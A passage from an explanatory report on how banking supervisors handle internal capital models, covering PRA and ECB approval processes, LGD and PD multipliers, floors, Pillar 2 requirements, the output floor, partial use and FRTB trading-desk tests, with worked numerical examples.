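The PRA still reviews models before approving them, but has promised to be quicker. According to the PRA's *Internal Ratings Based (IRB) model permissions*, a bank that wants to make a material change must first agree a submission slot. For applications submitted since 1 January 2026, the PRA checks the quality of the documents within four weeks. It then aims to decide within six months of telling the bank that the application is complete. The target is 18 months for a bank's first permission to use the IRB approach.

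These targets have exceptions. The PRA can pause the six-month clock whenever it asks for more information. An application resubmitted after feedback counts as new, and a bank that misses its slot has to agree another. The six-month target does not apply to a bank extending the IRB approach to a new class of loans, and the 18-month target is for banks with little to repair.

A British bank with the €20 billion portfolio above would report RWA of €8 billion for about seven months after applying, and could then report €6.4 billion. A euro area bank could report €7.84 billion almost immediately. It might wait longer than the British bank for the remaining €1.44 billion reduction, because Mercier and colleagues' average of 29 weeks for an investigation does not include the ECB's decision.

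The position reverses when a change raises risk weights, as many repairs do. If the new model raised the average weight from 40% to 48%, the euro area bank would report an extra €1.6 billion of RWA soon after applying. The British bank could keep reporting the lower figure until the PRA decided, unless the PRA required more capital in the meantime. The ECB's process therefore puts capital increases into effect sooner, while the PRA's may release capital sooner.

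### Early approval with a floor or inspection first

When a change raises risk weights, early approval is clearly better, because waiting for an inspection leaves the capital requirement too low for longer. When a change lowers them, the floor removes most of the immediate reward for an overoptimistic model, since a bank that understates its risk gains at most 2% until inspectors arrive. Behn and colleagues found evidence in Germany that this reward matters, as banks' risk estimates were lower when they counted towards capital.

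However, the floor is based on the bank's old risk weights. If the true weight of the €20 billion portfolio is 50%, a floor of 39.2% keeps the requirement close to a figure that was already too low. The floor also doesn't prevent a repair that is too small. A bank that should raise its weight from 40% to 50% could submit a model that raises it only to 42%, and the floor would have no effect. An inspection before approval might have caught this, but 42% is still closer to the true weight than the 40% the bank would have used while it waited.

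The floor depends on what counts as a bank's "current" risk weights, which the ECB did not define when it announced the reform. Suppose a model produces a risk weight of 40% and a limitation from an earlier inspection raises it to 48%. The bank then submits a repaired model that produces 42%. If the current weight includes the limitation, the floor is about 47%. If it does not, the floor is 39.2% and the bank can use its 42% at once. On €20 billion of exposures, that means about €1 billion less RWA than under the higher floor. The ECB keeps a limitation in force until it has confirmed the repair, which suggests that the higher floor would apply.

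If each floor were 98% of the risk weights in use just before that change, five successive changes could lower a bank's risk weights by almost 10% without an investigation. The ECB could prevent this by basing every floor on the original weights or by treating the later changes as sensitive cases.

A bank also faces a risk if inspectors make material findings after it has switched models. The consultancy KPMG warns that they could require extensive repairs, and that the bank might even have to reverse the change. In the example, going back to the old model would raise RWA from €7.84 billion to €8 billion, so the bank would need only €13 million more capital at 8%. Without the floor, it would need an extra €128 million at short notice, having perhaps already paid that money out to shareholders. The floor therefore protects the bank as well as its creditors. It offers less protection if the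 inspectors conclude that both models' risk weights were too low. A corrected weight of 45% would raise RWA to €9 billion, and the bank would need another €93 million.

The floor does not solve the practical problems of going back to the old model. The reform spares banks from running old and new models side by side, so a bank that has to go back may need to revive a system it has stopped maintaining. It may also have set interest rates and lending limits for many new loans using ratings it can no longer rely on. A cautious bank might keep the old model in working order until the investigation is over, but it would then lose part of the reform's benefit.

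The greatest uncertainty is how well the bank's own control function will do its new work, which includes some of the checks inspectors used to make before a change took effect. KPMG expects this function to be internal audit or the unit that independently validates models. The ECB argues that TRIM and a separate EBA programme of model repairs have substantially improved these functions, but TRIM's findings also give plenty of reason for doubt. In its review of general practices, the validation function and the management of model changes were among the areas with the most findings, and the new process relies on both. Validation was still among the most common subjects of findings in 2025.

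Control staff work for the bank whose model they are judging, and their colleagues want the change approved. The floor helps here too by reducing what the bank gains from a careless confirmation. The ECB can also reject a confirmation it does not find credible. KPMG expects supervisors to use their discretion over sensitive cases most often where a bank's control functions have performed badly. If it is right, a control function that vouches for a bad model will slow the bank's later applications, so a reputation for rejecting bad models will have some value to the bank. KPMG sells banks help with such applications, which is a reason to discount its advice to spend more on them, but its reading of the incentives is plausible.

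Supervisors face the hardest choice with the weakest banks, which are the most likely to have models in urgent need of repair and the least likely to have reliable validators. Sending all their changes through the slow process would protect against bad models but delay good repairs. A sensible compromise would be to let these banks immediately adopt changes that raise risk weights, and to inspect changes that lower them before they take effect. The ECB's rules allow this, since the ECB decides which cases are sensitive.

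The new process has been running for only two months, so it will be some time before anyone can judge how well the control functions perform. An investigation that began on 1 October and took the average 29 weeks would produce its report in late April 2027. The ECB is making more use of shorter, targeted investigations, so the first results could come sooner. The most informative figure will be how often inspectors find severe faults in changes that a control function had confirmed.

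## Setting the size of a multiplier, add-on or floor

A limitation that is too small leaves the bank with too little capital and may even let it gain by delaying the repair, while one that is too large makes the bank hold capital against risk it has not taken. When inspectors can measure a model's error, the supervisor can find the right size mostly by arithmetic. Otherwise, the supervisor usually sets a floor at the level of a simpler approach, which avoids having to guess.

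### The ECB's order of choice

For credit risk, the ECB followed a fairly consistent order in the decisions after TRIM:

1. It normally corrected the faulty input, such as PD or LGD, for each individual loan.
2. If a fault affected several inputs at once, or a correction at that level was not feasible, it set an add-on or a floor for the portfolio's total RWA.
3. If nobody could reliably measure the error and inspectors had general doubts about the estimates, it set a floor at the level that the foundation or standardised approach would produce.

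Correcting a model input changes each loan's capital requirement separately. If the bank uses the model's output to set interest rates, correcting the loss given default (LGD) also affects the rates on new loans. An add-on to the total can give the right amount of capital for the portfolio, but it leaves each loan's risk weight wrong.

The floor in the third step depended on how much of the model the inspectors doubted. If they doubted the LGD estimates, the ECB set a minimum LGD at the value the rules prescribe for the foundation approach. Some banks also model how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting. If inspectors doubted those estimates too, the ECB instead set a floor on RWA at the amount the foundation approach would produce. In a few cases they doubted the PDs as well, and the ECB set the RWA floor at the level of the standardised approach.

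Floors at the foundation level appeared in 36% of the decisions on loans to larger companies and banks, where loss data are scarce. The ECB considered such a floor milder than withdrawing permission for the LGD model. A bank under a floor can still repair its model or apply to return to a simpler approach.

### The formula for loans to companies

The effect of a corrected input depends on the formula that converts it into capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula for loans to companies, which simplifies to:

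K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × MA

RWA = 12.5 × K × the amount lent

K is the capital needed per euro lent, N is the cumulative normal distribution, and G is its inverse. As in the mortgage formula, the expression that starts with N is the default rate in a one-in-a-thousand bad year, and subtracting the PD leaves out ordinary losses. The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%.

R measures how closely companies' fortunes follow the economy. For companies with annual sales of €50 million or more, R is almost exactly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it falls from 24% for the safest companies to 12% for the riskiest. MA raises the requirement for longer loans, which have more time to deteriorate. For a loan with a maturity of M years, MA is (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

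LGD appears once in the formula, as a factor outside the brackets, so capital is proportional to it. If a supervisor multiplies every LGD by 1.3, RWA rise by exactly 30%. PD appears in four places, and its effect is weaker and less regular.

The 99.9% confidence level already provides some protection against model error, and the Basel Committee set it that high partly to guard against mistakes in banks' own estimates. But the level is the same for every bank, so a bank with a poor model gets no extra protection from it.

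### One portfolio, several corrections

Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion to companies, unsecured, with a PD of 1% and a maturity of 2.5 years. Its model estimates an LGD of 25%. The calculation runs as follows:

1. R is 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−0.5), or 0.193.
2. G(0.01) is −2.326 and G(0.999) is 3.090. The expression inside N is (−2.326 + 0.439 × 3.090) ÷ 0.898, or −1.079.
3. N(−1.079) is 14.0%, the share of these companies that would default in the very bad year. Subtracting the PD leaves 13.0%.
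4. b is 0.1375, so MA is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.206), or 1.26.
5. K is therefore 0.164 × LGD, and the risk weight, which is 12.5 times K, is 2.05 × LGD.

An LGD of 25% gives a risk weight of about 51%. The same multiplication works for any other correction to LGD. The bank in the table has total RWA of €80 billion before any correction and €11.2 billion of capital, all of it CET1.

| Remedy | LGD | Risk weight | RWA of the portfolio | Bank's CET1 ratio |
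|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 51% | €5.13 billion | 14.0% |
| LGD multiplier of 1.3 | 32.5% | 67% | €6.67 billion | 13.7% |
| LGD floor of 40% | 40% | 82% | €8.21 billion | 13.5% |
| LGD floor of 45% | 45% | 92% | €9.23 billion | 13.3% |

The 45% result agrees with the 92.32% in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), and the 40% result agrees with the 82.06% in its *Application guidance*.

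At the time of TRIM, the foundation value for unsecured senior loans was 45%, so the ECB's floor would have added €4.1 billion to this bank's RWA and cut its CET1 ratio by 0.68 percentage points. For this bank, the floor is equivalent to an LGD multiplier of 1.8. The multiplier of 1.3 would have cut the ratio by 0.26 percentage points.

The multiplier is the right choice if inspectors have evidence for it, such as a finding that the bank's actual losses on defaulted loans averaged 32.5%. Without such evidence, 1.3 is no easier to defend than 1.2 or 1.6. The 45% floor is not based on this bank's losses either, but the bank cannot call it arbitrary in the same way, because every bank on the foundation approach had to use 45%. The ECB gave equal treatment with those banks as one reason for choosing that floor.

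The floor's drawback is that it discards any useful information in the model's estimates. If the bank is right that some unsecured loans lose 25% on default and others 40%, both now need the same capital, and the bank has less reason to prefer the safer kind. Under the floor, the bank's incentive to repair the model depends on the true LGD. If it is 35%, a repaired model would lower RWA by about €2 billion, so the bank has good reason to fix it. If it is close to 45%, the bank would gain almost nothing and may prefer to give the model up.

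The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* now sets a lower foundation LGD of 40% for senior unsecured loans to ordinary companies, and keeps 45% for those to banks and other financial companies. It also sets a minimum of 25% for a bank's own estimate on unsecured loans to companies, so the model in the example is already at the lowest figure it could use. Banks may no longer model LGD at all for some borrowers, including certain large companies, so the current rules already impose much of what the ECB had to impose by decision for these borrowers.

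Collateral makes a foundation floor much less severe. Suppose the bank lends €100 against commercial property worth €100. The foundation rules discount the property by 40%, to €60. They give the €60 of the loan that this covers an LGD of 20%, and the uncovered €40 an LGD of 40%. The average is 28%, so a floor at this level would raise an estimate of 25% by only three percentage points, or 12%.

A floor at the standardised level is usually, but not always, the harshest of the ECB's options. The standardised risk weight for a company without a credit rating is generally 100%. At an LGD of 45%, the foundation approach gives a company with a PD of 0.1% a risk weight of about 30%, so a standardised floor would more than triple the requirement. At a PD of 2%, the foundation weight is about 115%, so a standardised floor would be lower. A supervisor that doubts a bank's PDs can't be sure which case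 applies.

### Sizing a multiplier when the error is measurable

A multiplier has the most solid basis when supervisors can redo the bank's calculation correctly. In an ECB example, a bank's loan book grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its annual default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The rules require the bank to average the seven annual rates, which gives 3.07%. Several banks in TRIM instead divided their total defaults by the sum of their annual borrower counts. In the example this gives 2.72%, because years with more borrowers count for more, and those years had lower default rates. The PD multiplier that corrects the mistake is 3.07 ÷ 2.72, or 1.13.

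The choice of years can lead to larger corrections. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005 to 2017 but only 0.8% over 2013 to 2017, because the shorter period leaves out the financial crisis. A supervisor that thought the longer period representative would need a PD multiplier of 2. Deciding which period is representative takes judgement, since the bank may have reason to think its current borrowers differ from those of 2008.

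Most of the multipliers that the ECB imposed were fairly small:

| | Retail and small-business loans | Loans to larger companies and banks |
|---|---|---|
| PD multipliers between 1.1 and 1.2 | Almost 57% | Almost 70% |
| PD multipliers above 1.5 | 10% | Almost 10% |
| LGD multipliers between 1.05 and 1.1 | Almost 89% | Almost 45% |
| LGD multipliers above 1.5 | Not reported | Almost 17% |

PD and LGD multipliers of the same size have different effects. For companies with a PD of 1%, multiplying PD by 1.2 raises RWA by about 6.5%, whereas multiplying LGD by 1.2 raises them by 20%. For mortgages with the same PD, the PD multiplier raises RWA by about 13%. The effect is smaller for companies partly because their formula lowers the correlation R as PD rises, while the mortgage formula holds it constant. A supervisor that wants to raise these companies' RWA by 10% through PD alone would need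 a multiplier of more than 1.3.

Correcting LGD or PD can also reduce a bank's CET1, which an add-on to RWA does not do. Banks on the IRB approach must deduct from CET1 any amount by which expected loss (PD × LGD × the amount lent) exceeds their provisions. In the €10 billion portfolio, raising LGD from 25% to 45% raises expected loss from €25 million to €45 million. If the bank has provisions of only €25 million, its CET1 falls by €20 million. That is small here, but for a portfolio of the same size with a PD of 5%, expected loss would rise by €100 million.

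A multiplier may not work for loans already in default. Their PD is 100%, so the ordinary formula would give a capital requirement of zero. The Basel rules instead set the requirement at the difference between the loan's LGD in bad conditions and the bank's best estimate of the loss. Some banks did not model these two figures separately. If a bank uses the same number for both, the requirement is zero, and multiplying it has no effect. The ECB could set a floor instead. Floors on the RWA of defaulted loans made up 17% of all the measures in its TRIM limitations, the same share as corrections to LGD.

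### The market-risk multiplier

Market risk rules apply a multiplier even to banks with good models. Under the older rules, which the EU still applies, a bank multiplies its average VaR over the past 60 trading days by at least 3, does the same with its stressed VaR, and adds the results. If the latest daily figure for either measure is higher than its multiplied average, the bank uses the daily figure instead. With the minimum multiplier, a bank with an average ten-day VaR of €40 million and an average ten-day stressed VaR of €90 million has a requirement of 3 × €130 million, or €390 million, which corresponds to RWA of about €4.9 billion.

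The multiplier rises with the number of days in the past 250 on which losses exceeded VaR. Up to four such days add nothing, five add 0.40, and the addition increases in steps to 1.00 for ten or more. Five days in 250 is 2%, which suggests that the bank's 99% VaR really covers only 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the true 99% figure is 2.326 ÷ 2.054, or 1.13, times as large, so the base of 3 has to rise by 13%, or 0.40. An accurate model will still have five or more such days in about 11% of years, so some banks get a higher multiplier through bad luck. The revised Basel rules keep the same steps but halve the amounts, from 0.20 for five days to 0.50 for ten or more.

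Supervisors can also add to the multiplier for weaknesses that inspectors find. During TRIM the ECB developed a common method for this, based on the number and severity of the findings a bank has not yet fixed. It applied the method to 30 banks, and the average addition was 0.63 for VaR and 0.65 for stressed VaR. For the bank in the example, additions of that size would raise the requirement by 21%, from €390 million to about €474 million.

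The common method raised the multiplier in about half of the cases, by around 0.5 on average. It lowered the VaR multiplier at eight banks and the stressed VaR multiplier at seven. National supervisors had set the earlier additions, so the mix of increases and cuts suggests that they had treated similar weaknesses differently. Overall, TRIM found about 900 problems with the market risk models of 31 banks and added €11 billion to their RWA, according to the Risk.net article *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models*.

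The revised Basel rules replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, and lower the base multiplier from 3 to 1.5. This does not halve the requirement, because banks calibrate expected shortfall to a period of market stress, which produces a higher figure. Supervisors can still add to the multiplier for weaknesses in the model. An addition of 0.63 would raise a base of 1.5 by 42%, twice its effect on a base of 3, so supervisors that keep their old scale would double the penalty in percentage terms. The revised rules also have a surcharge for trading desks whose models perform poorly.

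The same flaw can lead to both additions. If a model leaves out a risk that matters to the bank's trades, losses will probably exceed VaR more often, which triggers the backtesting addition. Inspectors may also record the omission as a finding, which counts towards the supervisor's own addition. The supervisor can allow for this overlap when it sets its addition, but the backtesting addition depends mechanically on the number of times losses exceeded VaR.

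### Changing RWA or setting a bank-specific requirement

Multipliers, add-ons and floors on a model's output all work by raising RWA. A supervisor can instead leave RWA unchanged and raise the percentage of RWA that the bank must hold as capital. The 8% minimum for all banks is known as Pillar 1, and the bank-specific requirement as Pillar 2. In the UK, the part of Pillar 2 that counts as a minimum requirement is called Pillar 2A.

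The PRA's *Pillar 2A review* (2026) converts an error in RWA into a capital requirement by multiplying the missing RWA by 8%. The review deals with gaps in the standardised approach, but the same conversion works for a model. In the example, the 45% LGD floor added €4.1 billion to RWA, so the equivalent Pillar 2 requirement is €328 million, or 0.41% of the bank's €80 billion of RWA.

The two remedies give the same minimum in euros but differ in other ways. The table assumes that the bank must also hold buffers of 3.5% of RWA.

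| | No remedy | Floor that raises RWA | Pillar 2 requirement instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWA | €80.0 billion | €84.1 billion | €80.0 billion |
| CET1 ratio | 14.0% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Required ratio, with buffers | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Minimum requirement | €6.40 billion | €6.73 billion | €6.73 billion |
| Buffers | €2.80 billion | €2.94 billion | €2.80 billion |
| Capital left over | €2.00 billion | €1.53 billion | €1.67 billion |

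Raising RWA increases the capital the bank needs by €144 million more than a Pillar 2 requirement would, because buffers are a percentage of RWA. It also lowers the CET1 ratio that investors watch. With a Pillar 2 requirement, the bank still reports 14.0%, and investors see the change only if they compare that with the higher required ratio.

A change to RWA also keeps up with the portfolio. If the bank doubles its company lending to €20 billion, the LGD floor gives every new loan the 92% weight. With the Pillar 2 requirement instead, the new loans get the understated weight of 51%, and the requirement grows only to about €350 million, while the missing capital grows to about €660 million. So a bank with only a Pillar 2 requirement can still gain by expanding the lending whose risk its model understates.

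A change to RWA is usually better than a Pillar 2 requirement for a fault in a particular model. A Pillar 2 requirement suits problems that no single input can capture, such as weak controls over all of a bank's models or a heavy concentration of loans in one industry. Pillar 1 assumes that a bank's lending is well diversified, so even a perfect PD model would miss the concentration.

Supervisors double count a fault when they use both remedies for it. If the ECB imposed the LGD floor on the example bank and also kept the 0.41% requirement, the bank would need about €345 million more capital than with the floor alone. This can easily happen by accident, because supervisors may set Pillar 2 in an annual review of the whole bank and the limitation in a separate decision on one model. Someone has to remove the Pillar 2 part when the limitation takes effect.

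Nine banks that responded to the PRA's consultation commented on how Pillar 2A fits with the rest of the capital rules, and some feared that it would cover the same risks as the buffers. The PRA replied that Pillar 2A corrects for risks that Pillar 1 misses or measures badly, while buffers absorb losses in a severe stress and are generally set on the assumption that the minimum is already right.

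The PRA's distinction is sound in principle, but the amounts could still overlap, and the PRA itself found a possible case. It had planned minimum risk weights for loans to some foreign governments, but decided to exempt loans secured by certain collateral. Existing rules already discount that collateral, and the PRA thought the discount and the minimum together might be overly conservative. Supervisors have to make a similar check for internal models, because a bank may already have added its own margin of conservatism for a fault that the supervisor's multiplier also covers.

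### How much TRIM and the British mortgage rules cost banks

TRIM raised the RWA of the models it examined by €275 billion (12%), and credit risk accounted for more than 90% of the increase. The combined CET1 ratio of the banks the ECB supervises fell by 0.60 percentage points. Loans to larger companies and banks accounted for 0.39 points of that fall, and retail and small-business loans for 0.17.

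That is less than the average fall of 0.71 points at individual banks. The average weights all banks equally, while the combined figure gives large banks more weight, so smaller banks probably lost somewhat more on average. The bank in the example, which lost 0.68 points to an LGD floor on one portfolio, would have been close to the average.

The ECB also found that the floors brought banks' LGD estimates for large companies much closer together. For portfolios with a foundation floor, however, the ECB's calculation assumed an average LGD of 45% on unsecured loans, so those estimates were bound to converge. The banks' capital requirements became more comparable, but the convergence is not evidence that their models measured losses any better.

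A floor can be expensive when risk weights start very low, as with British mortgages. The PRA (2021) set out two proposed minimums for banks that model UK residential mortgages: a 7% risk weight on every mortgage and a 10% average risk weight across all of them. The 10% average was among the new constraints that took effect on 1 January 2022.

A minimum average weight and a minimum weight for each loan affect different banks. A bank with equal amounts of mortgages at 4% and 18% has an average of 11%, so a 10% minimum average would not affect it, but a 7% minimum for each loan would raise its average to 12.5%. A bank whose mortgages all have a weight of 8% would have to raise its average to 10% under the first rule but would be unaffected by the second. A minimum average lets a bank keep very low weights on its safest loans if it has riskier ones to balance them. A minimum for each loan prevents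 this, but it gives very safe and fairly safe mortgages the same weight.

When the rules took effect, RWA at NatWest, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, rose by £14.8 billion and its CET1 ratio fell by 1.57 percentage points, according to *PRA's model clampdown costs NatWest 157bp of CET1 ratio*, another Risk.net article. That is about three times the median fall of 0.51 points in TRIM. The new constraints also required banks to recalibrate their loss estimates, so the 10% minimum accounts for only part of the change. Still, adding a few points has a large effect when risk weights are low. Raising the average weight from 7% to 10% increases RWA by 43%, whereas adding three points to a company portfolio with a weight of 51% increases RWA by about 6%.

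### The output floor

The output floor applies to every bank with internal models, whether or not a supervisor has found anything wrong. The bank calculates its total RWA twice, once with its models where it has permission and once with the standardised approach for everything. Its RWA may not be lower than 72.5% of the standardised total. According to the European Union's 2024 regulation, the Basel Committee agreed the floor in 2017 after an analysis showed that internal models tended to underestimate risk.

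The second Basel accord had an earlier, transitional floor. The BIS (Bank for International Settlements) rules set it at 95% of the requirement under the 1988 accord in the first year, then 90% and then 80%. It was meant to limit how fast requirements fell as banks moved to models. The new floor is permanent and is based on the current standardised approach, not on the 1988 accord, which regulators have abandoned.

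The EU is phasing in the floor, which rises from 55% in 2026 to 72.5% in 2030. In the meantime, banks may use lower standardised weights for some loans when they calculate the floor. These include loans to unrated companies that the bank itself judges to be of good quality and, if the member state allows it, low-risk mortgages. The concession for unrated companies exists because most European companies have no credit rating, and loans to them would otherwise get a much higher weight.

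Once fully in force, the output floor can reduce the extra capital that a supervisor's remedies require. Suppose the example bank's RWA would be €115 billion under the standardised approach. The output floor is then 72.5% of that, or €83.4 billion. This is above the €80 billion its models produce, so its CET1 ratio is 13.4% before any limitation. The LGD multiplier of 1.3 would raise modelled RWA to €81.5 billion, which is still below the output floor, so the bank would need no extra capital. The LGD floor of 45% would raise modelled RWA by €4.1 billion to €84.1 billion, but the bank would need extra capital only for the €0.7 billion above the output floor.

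In such a case the multiplier no longer gives the bank a reason to repair its model, because the repair would not lower its capital requirement. A supervisor could respond with a larger multiplier, but that would raise the requirement by more than the error justifies. A repair deadline, backed by the threat of revoking permission to use the model, would work better.

The output floor also can't replace limitations on individual models. It applies to the bank's total, so a bank can badly understate the risk of one portfolio and still be well above the floor because its other models are cautious or it uses the standardised approach for much of its lending. In 2026, when the percentage is 55%, the example bank's floor would be only €63.3 billion, and the bank would still bear the full cost of either LGD correction.

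The output floor can also cause double counting. A supervisor may have set a Pillar 2 requirement because it thought a bank's models understated risk, and the floor may later correct the same understatement. When the floor starts to bind, the EU's 2024 amendments to the Capital Requirements Directive prohibit the bank's Pillar 2 requirement from rising in euros as a result. They also require the supervisor to review the requirement and remove any part that covers the same risk twice.

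## Moving part of a bank to the standardised approach

A supervisor that trusts a bank's mortgage model but not its company loan model can leave the mortgage model in use and move the company loans to the standardised approach. This arrangement, called partial use, can also arise when a bank never built a model for some portfolios or asked to give one up. Regulators are willing to impose partial use but wary of letting banks choose it, because a bank could lower its capital requirement by picking whichever approach gives the lower figure for each portfolio, even if all its models were sound.

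### Why a bank may not choose freely

Suppose a bank has two €10 billion portfolios of loans to companies without credit ratings, one safe and one risky. The standardised risk weight is 100% for both. The bank's model, which is accurate, gives 50% for the safe portfolio and 130% for the risky one.

| Method | RWA, safe loans | RWA, risky loans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised approach for both | €10 billion | €10 billion | €20 billion |
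| Model for both | €5 billion | €13 billion | €18 billion |
| Model for the safe loans only | €5 billion | €10 billion | €15 billion |

The last row is €3 billion below the accurate figure, which cuts the capital requirement by €240 million at 8%. The standardised weight is roughly right for a mixture of good and bad borrowers, but it is too low for the borrowers that remain once the bank has taken the good ones out.

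The Basel credit risk rules therefore expect a bank that models part of an asset class, such as loans to companies, to extend the model to the rest of the class. With the supervisor's approval, the bank can leave out portfolios that are immaterial in size and risk. Earlier versions expected it to extend models to nearly its whole loan book. A bank can now decide class by class, which makes it easier to model only the classes where modelling benefits the bank.

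The older market risk rules instead grant permission for one category of risk at a time, such as foreign exchange or commodities. According to the PRA (2025), the model must also cover a "significant share" of the bank's positions in that category, so a bank cannot get permission for a model that covers only a few convenient trades.

A portfolio can stay exempt from a bank's models after the reason for the exemption has gone. The ECB reviewed general practices at 55 banks and found that most did not properly monitor the portfolios they had permanently left out of their models. Most also had no thresholds for checking whether an exemption was still appropriate. If there is no threshold, a portfolio could grow from €300 million to €3 billion and stay on the standardised approach with no check on its exemption. The extension of models across the bank and permanent partial use accounted for 11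 of the review's 45 findings of outright non-compliance, second only to internal validation.

### Three routes to the same capital requirement

Suppose inspectors doubt a bank's model for a €10 billion portfolio of company loans. The model gives an average risk weight of 70%, the standardised weight is 100%, and a corrected model would give 85%. The portfolio can reach the standardised weight in three ways.

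| Route | Who starts it | RWA now | How the bank gets to €8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permission | Supervisor | €10 billion | It applies to extend the model to the portfolio again |
| Floor at the standardised result | Supervisor | €10 billion | It repairs the model and the supervisor lifts the floor |
| Reversion | Bank, with approval | €10 billion | It applies for permission again |

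The supervisor can limit the permission under Article 101, or bar the model from a named portfolio through a limitation. The bank must then regain permission to use the model for that portfolio. The ECB now floors an extension at the current risk weights, so the bank would stay at €10 billion until inspectors had examined the model. Under a standardised floor, the bank keeps its permission while it repairs the model.

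The ECB judged a floor less severe than revocation because the bank can still choose between repairing the model and reverting to a simpler approach. But the floor can require more capital. It is only a minimum, so if the model produced a weight of 110%, the bank would report RWA of €11 billion under the floor but only €10 billion after losing the model. It would also keep paying for the model's data, staff and validation. The floor is milder because the bank may get a lower requirement later, and the value of that chance depends mostly on the size of the portfolio.

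In the example, the repair would lower RWA by €1.5 billion and release €120 million of capital at an 8% capital requirement. If capital costs the bank eight percentage points a year more than its other funding, that saves almost €10 million a year, probably enough to justify the repair. On a €500 million portfolio, the same repair would save about €0.5 million a year, and the bank might well prefer to give up the model.

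A floor suits a model that the bank can repair and wants to keep. If the bank built the model for borrowers in one country and then used it in another where it has little data, repairing it would amount to building a new model, so it makes more sense for the supervisor to limit the permission to the original country.

Reversion has its own test. Article 149 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation normally requires the bank to show three things:

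1. It is not asking for the simpler approach in order to reduce its capital requirement.
2. The nature and complexity of its exposures make the simpler approach necessary.
3. The change will not materially harm its solvency or its ability to manage risk.

The EU's 2024 reform added a simpler procedure, open until July 2027, that a bank can use once to return whole classes of loans to the standardised approach. The bank must give six months' notice, and the supervisor has three months to object. The request must not be an attempt to exploit differences between the rules (regulatory arbitrage).

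Both procedures require the supervisor to judge the bank's motive, which is difficult. The bank in the first example could truthfully say that its model for risky loans was expensive to maintain, even though reversion would also cut its RWA by €3 billion. The supervisor can learn more by comparing RWA under the model and the standardised approach than by asking for the bank's reasons. If the model gives the higher figure and has no known serious fault, the supervisor can refuse the request or add the difference to the bank's Pillar 2 requirement.

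### Trading desks that pass or fail every quarter

For credit risk, a supervisor decides each case of partial use. Under the revised Basel rules for market risk, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), most of these decisions follow a formula. The rules apply to each trading desk, a group of traders who run a defined set of positions. A desk whose model fails moves to the standardised approach while the others keep their models.

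The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* sets two tests, each covering about a year of trading. The first is backtesting. A desk fails if its losses exceed its 99% VaR on more than 12 days, or its 97.5% VaR on more than 30 days. With an accurate model, losses would exceed the 99% VaR on two or three days and the 97.5% VaR on about six, so a desk fails only at about five times the expected number.

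The profit and loss attribution test is more demanding. Each day the bank revalues the desk's positions from the previous evening in two ways, once with the pricing system that the traders use and once with the risk model. The test compares the two series of gains and losses over 250 days with two statistics:

- **Spearman correlation.** The bank ranks the days from worst to best in each series and measures how well the rankings agree. A value of 1 means that they agree perfectly.
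- **Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.** This is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the desk lost more than €1 million on 20% of days according to the pricing system but on only 10% according to the risk model, the gap is at least 0.10.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk uses the model |
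| Amber | Any result that is neither green nor red | | The desk uses the model, and the bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk moves to the standardised approach |

A red desk can return to the model only with a green result and satisfactory backtesting over the past 12 months. A desk already on the model can stay there with an amber result, and this difference stops desks near the boundary from switching every quarter. The bank must also get at least 10% of its market risk requirement from desks that qualify, or it can no longer use models for any of its market risk. If a crisis disrupts many banks' models at once, supervisors may let the affected desks keep using their models, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

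### The amber surcharge, with three desks

The BIS text of the Basel standard bases the surcharge on the difference between the standardised and modelled requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/878* (2025) writes the same rule as:

Surcharge = k × (S − M), or zero if M is larger than S

k = 0.5 × (A ÷ T)

S is the standardised requirement for all the desks still on the model, taken together, and M is the modelled requirement for the same desks. To find k, the bank also calculates a standardised requirement for each of these desks separately. T is the sum of these requirements for all the desks, and A is the sum for the amber desks. The EU calls the amber zone yellow and also has an orange zone, which it treats like red.

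Take a bank with three desks:

| Desk | Zone | Standardised requirement on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | Green | €100 million |
| Corporate bonds | Amber | €60 million |
| Equity derivatives | Red | €40 million |

The first two desks keep using the internal model. Some of their risks offset each other, so their joint standardised requirement S is €150 million, slightly less than the sum of their separate requirements. Their modelled requirement M is €90 million.

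1. k is 0.5 × 60 ÷ 160, or 0.1875.
2. The surcharge is 0.1875 × (150 − 90), or €11.25 million.
3. The equity derivatives desk adds its full standardised requirement of €40 million.
4. The total is 90 + 11.25 + 40, or €141.25 million.

If all three desks had been green, the model might have given a requirement of €105 million for them together. The two bad results therefore raise the requirement by 35%, or about €450 million of RWA. Most of the increase comes from the red desk, which added €15 million to the model's total and now has a requirement of €40 million. Part of that rise comes from lost diversification, because the rules add the two groups' requirements together and a gain on the bond desks can no longer offset a loss on the equity desk.

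The surcharge is at most half of what the bank's models save, and it reaches half only if every desk on the models is amber. It depends on the average saving across all these desks, not on the amber desk's own saving. If the corporate bond desk accounted for €40 million of the €60 million saving, half of that would be €20 million, but the surcharge would still be only €11.25 million. The surcharge is therefore too mild for an amber desk whose model produces unusually low figures, which is the desk a supervisor should worry about most.

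The EU's version of the revised rules will start without the surcharge. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), banks will calculate the attribution test only for monitoring until the end of 2029, with no direct effect on capital. The Commission says several desks have struggled to pass even where the model may not be at fault. This is plausible for a well-hedged desk. Its daily gains and losses are small, so a minor difference in market data between the two systems can change how the days rank and sharply lower the correlation. The Commission also pointed to other jurisdictions that had made the test non-binding. The explanation accompanying the regulation mentions no similar relief for desk-level backtesting.

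### Banks that leave their models by choice

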